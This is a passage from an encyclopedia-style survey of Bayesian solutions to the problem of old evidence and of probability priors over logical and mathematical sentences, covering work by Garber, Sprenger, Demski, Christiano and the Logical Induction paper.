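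However, the proviso excludes many ordinary cases. Eells supposes that a scientist knows E and thinks T is as likely to entail not-E as E. If T entails not-E, T is false. So if the scientist learns only that T entails one or the other, P(T) cannot then be above ½. If P(T) was 0.6 beforehand, learning this lowers it, and Jeffrey's theorem no longer applies. Yet learning that T entails E could still raise P(T) well above 0.6.

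In *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, Sprenger (2015) adds that Jeffrey confuses a reason to work on a theory with a reason to believe it. A theory that makes a prediction about the tides is more worth testing than one that makes none, but it also has one more way to be wrong. In 1992, John Earman proposed a different condition, under which T is more probable if it entails E than if it entails neither E nor not-E. Sprenger objects that this condition nearly assumes the conclusion.

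Hartmann and Fitelson, in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2015), replace entailment with adequate explanation and also consider whether T's main rival explains E. They assume that T is more probable if it alone explains E than if only the rival does or if neither does. They also assume that if both explain E, T is more probable than if only the rival does, and at least as probable as if neither does. These assumptions imply that learning that T explains E raises P(T), and the argument does not require E to be certain.

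Sprenger's own solution uses the probabilities of an imagined scientist who understands the theories but does not know all the observations. It relies mainly on the assumption that if T is false, learning what T entails should not affect confidence in E. For example, if Steven has cancelled a ski trip, learning that he would have bought a new jacket if he had gone gives nobody a reason to change their mind about whether he will buy one. Sprenger also assumes that E is certain if T is true and entails it, and not too probable if T is true but does not entail it. Under these assumptions, T is more probable given both E and the entailment than given E alone.

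Using an imagined scientist raises the problem of counterfactual beliefs again. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, objects that the historical problem is about people who already know E, so a solution has to explain why their confidence rises. Eells doubts that any general condition will cover all the right cases, because the effect of an entailment depends on what T and E are about and what else the person believes. The acupuncture example supports his doubt. Bayesians also have no general rule, beyond the definition of confirmation, for when ordinary evidence should raise confidence in a theory.

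### What the sign ⊢ means

Garber's agent must still be certain of every tautology of L*, however long its truth table. Yet it may doubt "everything red is red", because L* does not analyse the word "everything". Eells thinks that whether a rational person may doubt a logical fact should depend on how complex the fact is, but he offers no measure of complexity. Gaifman at least limits the agent's work by using a finite set of sentences, but Garber's construction has no such limit.

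Garber admits an oddity within L* as well. If A entails B by truth table, the agent must be certain of "not-A or B" but may still doubt "A ⊢ B". He replies that knowing a sentence to be true is different from knowing it to be a logical truth. He is also willing to require certainty about such simple entailments, since a physical theory and its predictions are usually connected by richer logic. But his condition also allows an agent to be certain that A entails B and that B entails C, yet doubt that A entails C. Garber could add a rule against this, but he warns that each new rule brings the agent closer to omniscience.

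Van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, argues that a sign governed only by modus ponens need not mean "entails", because "A and B" also satisfies Garber's condition. A Bayesian could insist that Einstein must have conditionalized on something, call it "T ⊢ E", and prove the same theorems about it. Van Fraassen thinks Garber's theorems are about entailment only if the sign also obeys conditional proof, the rule that lets us conclude that A entails B after deriving B from the assumption A.

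Van Fraassen translates this rule into probabilities. If B would remain certain given A whatever the agent learned later, then P(A ⊢ B) must be 1. Conditionalization never makes a certain sentence uncertain, so if E is certain now, the rule gives T ⊢ E probability 1 for every theory T. Again, Einstein could not discover that his theory entails E, because he would already be certain of it.

This translation seems too strong. Conditional proof requires deriving E from T, and an astronomer who is certain of E because of a telescope observation has not derived it from anything. Garber had already rejected a similar rule because it would make every theory certain to entail every known fact. But van Fraassen is right that Garber's condition does not give the sign its meaning. As Garber says, the user has to supply that meaning from outside the calculator.

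### Does the entailment confirm the theory, or does the evidence?

Glymour knew of Garber's solution before *Theory and Evidence* appeared and thought it correct in a sense, but he considered degrees of belief a side issue. He cared about the structural connection between theory and evidence, which he analysed as using the evidence, together with other assumptions, to compute an instance of the theory. Garber replied that suitable assumptions can connect almost any evidence to almost any theory. With a contrived enough formula, figures from a sociological survey become an instance of an equation in physics. He argued that we need degrees of belief to explain why nobody takes such a connection seriously.

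Howson objects that Garber treats the wrong thing as the evidence. He argues that a statement of entailment is a statement of arithmetic about strings of symbols, and he finds it bizarre that arithmetic should confirm a theory of gravity. Einstein and other physicists said that Mercury's motion confirmed general relativity. Howson accepts that discovering the entailment probably raised Einstein's confidence, but he points out that a drug might do the same without being evidence.

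His alternative is to treat probability as a relation between a sentence and a stated body of information, which can leave out facts that everyone knows. If it leaves out the Mercury observations, their probability is about 1 given general relativity and tiny given the older theory. Suppose the tiny probability is one in a million and the odds on general relativity start at only 1 to 1,000. The observations then multiply those odds by a million, to 1,000 to 1 in favour.

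This is a good account of how strongly the evidence supports the theory, but it answers the ahistorical question. Putting the probability of the observations at 1 requires knowing what general relativity predicts, which Einstein did not know until he had done the calculation. The comparison with a drug also seems unfair, because the calculation gave Einstein a reason for his new confidence. Howson himself ends by calling for an account of probability in mathematics, where the agent is unavoidably uncertain about what follows from what.

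Kinney (2017), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, accepts Garber's original solution for the sake of argument but argues against extending it to explanations that make E only probable. Doctors might know that a patient has lung cancer and then learn that smoking explains lung cancer. If they already knew how often smokers and non-smokers get the disease, the explanation gives them no further reason to think that the patient smokes. If they did not, those frequencies are new evidence, so the problem of old evidence does not arise.

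Kinney then considers a case without any figures. Two materials are stored together for the first and only time, the warehouse catches fire, and a later theory makes the fire probable. Learning that the theory explains the fire could help confirm it here, but Kinney sees no independent reason to accept Hartmann and Fitelson's assumptions about the explanation. He argues similarly against Sprenger. If he is right, Garber's approach works best for theories that strictly entail the known facts, as in its original form.

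Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, report that every proposed solution has drawbacks and that none is definitive. They suggest that a theory gains support when people become more confident that it is the only way to account for the known facts. *Fragmentation and old evidence* divides a person's beliefs into separate fragments, much as Elga and Rayo do, and argues that rival solutions already depend on something similar.

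Garber does not explain how a person should arrive at a probability of 0.4 for an entailment they have not yet checked. He treats the number as an ordinary prior that the user supplies. That may be enough for a physicist with one theory and one anomaly, who can draw on experience of similar calculations, but it does not help someone who wants reasonable probabilities for all mathematical sentences at once.

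## Priors over all mathematical sentences and how far they can be computed: Hutter, Demski and Christiano

Between 2012 and 2014, computer scientists proposed several priors that cover every sentence of a formal language but differ greatly in how much computation they need. Marcus Hutter and his co-authors defined a prior that no program can approach. A program can approach Abram Demski's, but it can't calculate how close it has come. Paul Christiano aimed for one that could be computed in a reasonable time.

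### Learning a general law from its instances

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, keep full coherence and ask which coherent priors allow an agent to learn general laws. Suppose an agent sees one black raven after another. Let G be "all ravens are black" and let Fₙ be "the first n ravens are black". Since G entails Fₙ, conditionalization gives

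P(G given Fₙ) = P(G) / P(Fₙ)

As n grows, P(Fₙ) never rises, and it never drops below P(G). The agent's confidence in G therefore approaches 1 only if P(G) is positive and P(Fₙ) converges to P(G). If P(G) is 0.1 but P(Fₙ) levels off at 0.15, confidence in G never exceeds two thirds, however many black ravens the agent sees.

The Gaifman condition, which Haim Gaifman introduced in 1964, requires the probability of a universal claim to be the limit of the probability that its first n instances are all true. The Cournot condition, named after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, requires every possible sentence to have a probability above 0. Cournot is associated with the principle that an event of probability 0, singled out in advance, will not happen. Gaifman and Snir call priors that meet the Cournot condition non-dogmatic, because no evidence can raise a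 probability of 0.

A natural-looking prior can prevent an agent from ever learning a general law. Suppose the agent treats the colour of each raven as a separate toss of a fair coin. Then P(Fₙ) is (½)ⁿ, which shrinks to 0 as n grows, so P(G) is 0. Even after a million black ravens, the agent gives the next one an even chance of being black and is certain that a non-black raven exists. An agent that instead begins with 0.1 on the law and 0.9 on the coin tosses is 99% confident in the law after ten black ravens. Hutter and colleagues conclude that a prior has to take general sentences into account from the start, even if the agent only wants to predict the next raven.

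### Things without names

The simplest requirement, which Hutter and colleagues call the strong Cournot condition, is that every sentence true in some possible world has a positive probability. It conflicts with Gaifman's condition because a world can contain things that have no name. In a language whose only name is *a*, the sentence "something is not black, although *a* is" is true in a world with one black object, called *a*, and one object that is not black. But under the Gaifman condition, the sentence's probability depends only on its instances for named things. The only such instance is "*a* is not black, although *a* is", a contradiction, so the sentence gets probability 0.

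Arithmetic has the same difficulty. The numerals name 0, 1, 2 and so on, but first-order axioms for arithmetic are also true in worlds with extra "non-standard" numbers that come after all of these. In such a world, a law can hold for every number that has a numeral and still be false, because it fails for a non-standard number.

Hutter and colleagues therefore weaken the Cournot condition. They require a positive probability only for sentences that are true in some separating world, meaning one where any two different functions that the language can describe differ for some input that has a name. (Properties count as functions whose value is "true" or "false".) They then build a prior that meets both this condition and Gaifman's:

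1. List all the sentences that are true in at least one separating world.
2. For the sentence in place i, choose one separating world where it is true and give that world a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1.
3. Let P(A) be the total weight of the chosen worlds in which A is true.

If "all ravens are black" is ninth on the list, it starts with a probability of at least 1/90. As the agent observes more black ravens, its confidence in this claim approaches 1, as it does for every other universal claim that is true in a separating world. Hutter and colleagues also prove the converse, that an agent can learn all these claims only if its prior meets both conditions.

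The theorem gives no guarantee about speed. The starting values also depend on the arbitrary order of the list and choice of worlds. If the raven law were 9,000th on the list instead of ninth, its guaranteed minimum would be about one in 81 million. Gaifman and Snir offer some reassurance by proving that agents whose priors rule out the same things will almost certainly come to agree as evidence accumulates. But the theorem doesn't establish how long this takes, and "almost certainly" is measured by the agents' own priors.

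### The price of an open mind

No computer could follow the three steps above, because no program can decide which sentences belong on the list. For this reason, Hutter and colleagues call the reasoning agent in their worked example fictitious. They leave the search for good approximations to later work.

A better construction would not remove the problem. Gaifman and Snir studied a language that combines arithmetic with symbols for observable facts, such as the result of a coin's thirteenth toss. They ranked priors by the complexity of the formula needed to define the probabilities of simple observations, and proved that a prior that allows for more hypotheses must be more complex.

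Coin tosses give the simplest example of why every computable prior is dogmatic about some computable hypothesis. Suppose a program can compute a prior's forecasts for the tosses. Another program can then build a sequence of heads and tails by always choosing a result to which the prior, given the tosses so far, assigns a probability below 0.6. One of the two results always qualifies. Because the sequence is computable, some sentence of the language describes it. But the prior gives the first n tosses of the sequence a joint probability below 0.6ⁿ, which shrinks to 0 as n grows, so it must give probability 0 to the sentence that describes the whole sequence.

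A more basic objection for logical uncertainty is that Gaifman and Snir's framework gives every sentence of pure arithmetic probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A claim about particular numbers, such as 7 × 143 = 1001, can be settled by calculation. The Gaifman condition then gives a claim about all numbers probability 1 if every instance is true and 0 otherwise, and repeating this step covers sentences with further layers of "all" and "some".

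A coherent agent can doubt that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but not if it also satisfies the Gaifman condition and knows how to add and multiply. Gaifman and Snir point out that no formula of arithmetic can define such a prior, because the formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski had shown to be impossible. So no program can compute the prior, even in the limit. These priors describe an agent that is uncertain about empirical matters, such as ravens and coins, but already knows all of arithmetic.

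### Theories made of random sentences

Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) starts from the universal prior that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s for predicting sequences of bits. Under this prior, a sequence's probability is the chance that a general-purpose computer fed random bits will print it. If we numbered all the sentences of logic and let bit n record whether sentence n is true, the resulting prior would ignore the logical relations between sentences, so an agent that had accepted both A and B could still doubt "A and B". The computer would also have to print the bits in numerical order, but a search for theorems generally doesn't find them in that order.

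Demski instead builds theories out of random sentences. A simple random grammar produces sentences one at a time, with short ones more likely than long ones. The process keeps each new sentence unless it contradicts those already kept, and it never stops. P(A) is the chance that the process keeps A at some point.

This prior is coherent. A provable sentence never contradicts a consistent collection, so it is kept whenever it is drawn, and in an endless run it is certain to be drawn. A refutable sentence is never kept. If A entails B and A has been kept, no sentence that contradicts B can be added, so B will be kept too. Each run produces a complete consistent theory, so the prior is a probability distribution over such theories, as every coherent prior must be.

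Suppose the grammar can produce only five sentences, all equally likely: p, not-p, q, not-q and "p implies q". The chance that q is kept depends on which sentence comes first.

| First sentence kept | What settles q | Chance that q is kept |
|---|---|---|
| p | q or "p implies q" arrives before not-q, or the reverse | 2/3 |
| not-p | q arrives before not-q, or the reverse | 1/2 |
| q | already settled | 1 |
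| not-q | already settled | 0 |
| p implies q | depends on the next new sentence | 5/8 |

In the last row, the next new sentence is equally likely to be p (which forces q), not-p (which leaves q with probability 1/2), q or not-q. The probability of q in that row is therefore the average of 1, 1/2, 1 and 0, which is 5/8. Averaging the five rows gives P(q) = 67/120, or about 0.56. This exceeds one half because q can also follow from p and "p implies q". The prior also makes p evidence for q. Both are kept with probability 37/120 and p with probability 53/120, so P(q given p) is 37/53, or about 0.70.

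### Longer and longer searches for contradictions

A program cannot carry out this process exactly, because it has no general way to tell whether a new sentence contradicts the old ones. Demski's approximation searches for contradictions for a limited time and raises the limit after every round. To estimate P(A), it works as follows:

1. Begin a round with no sentences.
2. Draw a sentence, add it to the collection and search for a contradiction for t steps. If the search finds one, remove the new sentence.
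3. Repeat until the collection contains A or not-A, and record which.
4. Increase t by one and begin a new round.

The estimate is the share of rounds that ended with A. Any given contradiction can be found in finite time, so undetected ones become rarer as t grows, and Demski proves that the estimate approaches P(A). The prior is therefore computable in the limit, which is the best possible result because no program can compute a coherent prior's probabilities to a requested accuracy.

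In the toy example, a search that is too short might detect only direct negations, such as q and not-q. Each round would then keep whichever of the two came first, so the estimate of P(q) would be 1/2. If each round continued until no more sentences could be added, a quarter of the collections would contain p, "p implies q" and not-q, which together are contradictory. Once the search is long enough to find that contradiction, new rounds keep q with probability 67/120 and the estimate starts to rise.

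The drift can be very slow, because early mistakes stay in the count. Suppose the search needs a million steps to find a sentence's refutation, and until then half of the rounds keep the sentence. After two million rounds the estimate is still about 1/4, although the program has rejected the sentence in every round of the second million. Someone who did not know about the refutation could not tell whether the estimate was about to settle.

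The unfinished estimates are still arguably the most interesting part of the proposal, because the available time determines what the reasoner can overlook, whereas Gaifman's 2004 theory needs someone to fix a set of sentences in advance. Demski notes that if the proof of a theorem is too long to find, the approximation treats the theorem like any unproved sentence, and its probability depends on how well it fits the evidence. A general claim should then tend to become more probable as its instances are confirmed, much as Pólya described for conjectures. Demski adds that this cannot be made precise without further assumptions about the approximation.

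### Why instances never bring certainty

Demski concedes that seeing more and more instances of a general claim does not bring its probability to 1 under this prior, because the prior gives positive probability to the claim failing only for non-standard numbers.

Suppose we number all possible proofs, and let G be the claim that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. Assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so that G is true. Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory with seven axioms, proves each instance of G, because checking a single proof is a finite calculation. Now suppose we add an eighth axiom, which states that some number does encode a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. The new theory is consistent, since by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem even Peano arithmetic cannot refute the added axiom. It proves every instance of G but also proves that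 G is false.

These eight sentences have some chance c of being the first eight that Demski's process keeps. Every instance the agent checks is true both in theories that contain G and in theories that contain these eight sentences, so the joint probability of the instances never falls below P(G) + c, however many it checks. The probability of G given the instances therefore never exceeds P(G)/(P(G) + c). If P(G) were 0.01 and c were 0.001, the agent's confidence in G would always stay below 0.91.

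Any consistent sentence might be the first one drawn, so Demski's prior satisfies the strong Cournot condition and must violate the Gaifman condition for claims about the natural numbers. Demski says that this fits the semantics of first-order logic but seems undesirable in other cases. Someone who means only the natural numbers would want to rule out the eight-axiom theory and all others like it. Accepting G rules out that theory, but no single true first-order sentence rules out all of them. A prior that met the Gaifman condition for arithmetic would have to contain all arithmetical truth, and no program could approximate it, even in the limit. A prior that is computable in the limit must therefore sometimes fail to learn from instances, which seems worth accepting for the sake of computability.

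Peano arithmetic raises a further difficulty because it has infinitely many axioms, and Demski's process adds sentences one at a time. The forum post *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes a modified prior that instead draws random programs, each of which prints a possibly infinite list of sentences. A single draw can then add all the axioms of Peano arithmetic, so together they have positive probability. The post counts this as the main advance over the original prior.

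### Mathematics as hidden structure

A reasoner with limited time needs probabilities it can compute in that time. In *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*, Christiano (2014) proposes a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to first-order sentences and updates them on observations. He says the main technical difficulty is to relax the requirement of logical consistency enough that a limited reasoner can meet it, while preserving useful inferences and correct updating.

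*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) groups this approach with those of Hacking and Demski. According to the paper, all three require P(A) ≤ P(B) only after the reasoner has proved that A entails B.

Christiano also treats mathematical theories as latent structure, a term from statistics for something unobserved that explains patterns in observations. On this view, ordinary observations can be evidence about abstract mathematics. For example, someone unsure whether 91 is prime might watch a child arrange 91 pebbles in a rectangle with several rows and columns. The arrangement is possible only because 91 = 7 × 13, so seeing it shows that 91 is not prime, without a written proof. A calculator's display can also be evidence about a product, though weaker if the calculator might be faulty.

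This fits how people learn mathematics, much of which they get from teachers, books and machines. It also removes the sharp line that Garber's critics drew between evidence and calculation, because a calculation is a physical process with an observable result.

### The right value before there is a proof

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty*, still judged that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed. *Logical Induction* explains that a reasoner allowed to violate P(A) ≤ P(B) until it finds a proof that A entails B still lacked a rule for which probabilities to assign in the meantime, for instance when it only suspects the entailment.

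*New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that published much of this work, splits the problem into two parts. The first is to assign probabilities that respect the logical relations a reasoner discovers between claims. The second is to learn from frequencies, so that if 90% of similar claims have turned out true, the reasoner gives the next one a probability of 0.9. Part of the difficulty is deciding which claims count as similar.

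Demski's prior handles logical relations but is poor at frequencies. Suppose an agent learns that exactly 90% of the numbers below some enormous bound have a property, then considers one particular number below the bound. The statistic is compatible with the sentence saying that this number has the property and with the sentence saying that it doesn't. If the grammar produces these two sentences about equally often, each is about equally likely to be kept first, and the probability stays near one half instead of rising to 0.9.

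The Benford test makes the demand for frequencies precise. Its name comes from Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many collections of numbers. For example, the proportion of powers of 3 that begin with a 1 is the base-10 logarithm of 2, or about 30.1%. The test uses a sequence of numbers that grows so fast that nobody could compute the first digits of more than a few of them. For each number, the reasoner assigns a probability to the sentence stating that it begins with a 1. As far as anyone can tell, the digits follow Benford's law and no quick calculation predicts them better. A reasoner passes if its probabilities for these sentences approach 0.301.

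Full coherence requires a probability of 0 or 1 for every sentence in the test. An agent that considers the nine possible first digits equally likely would answer 1/9, and one that considers each sentence as likely as its negation would answer 1/2. The relaxed laws of Hacking and Gaifman permit 0.301, but also the other answers.

In September 2016 *Logical Induction* proposed a single criterion for both subproblems. The paper treats a reasoner's degree of belief in a sentence A on a given day as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. A reasoner meets the criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum, counting only traders whose strategies can be computed quickly (in polynomial time). A reasoner that kept assigning probability one half to the Benford sentences would fail, because a trader could keep selling it tickets for 50 cents when only about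 30% of them pay out.
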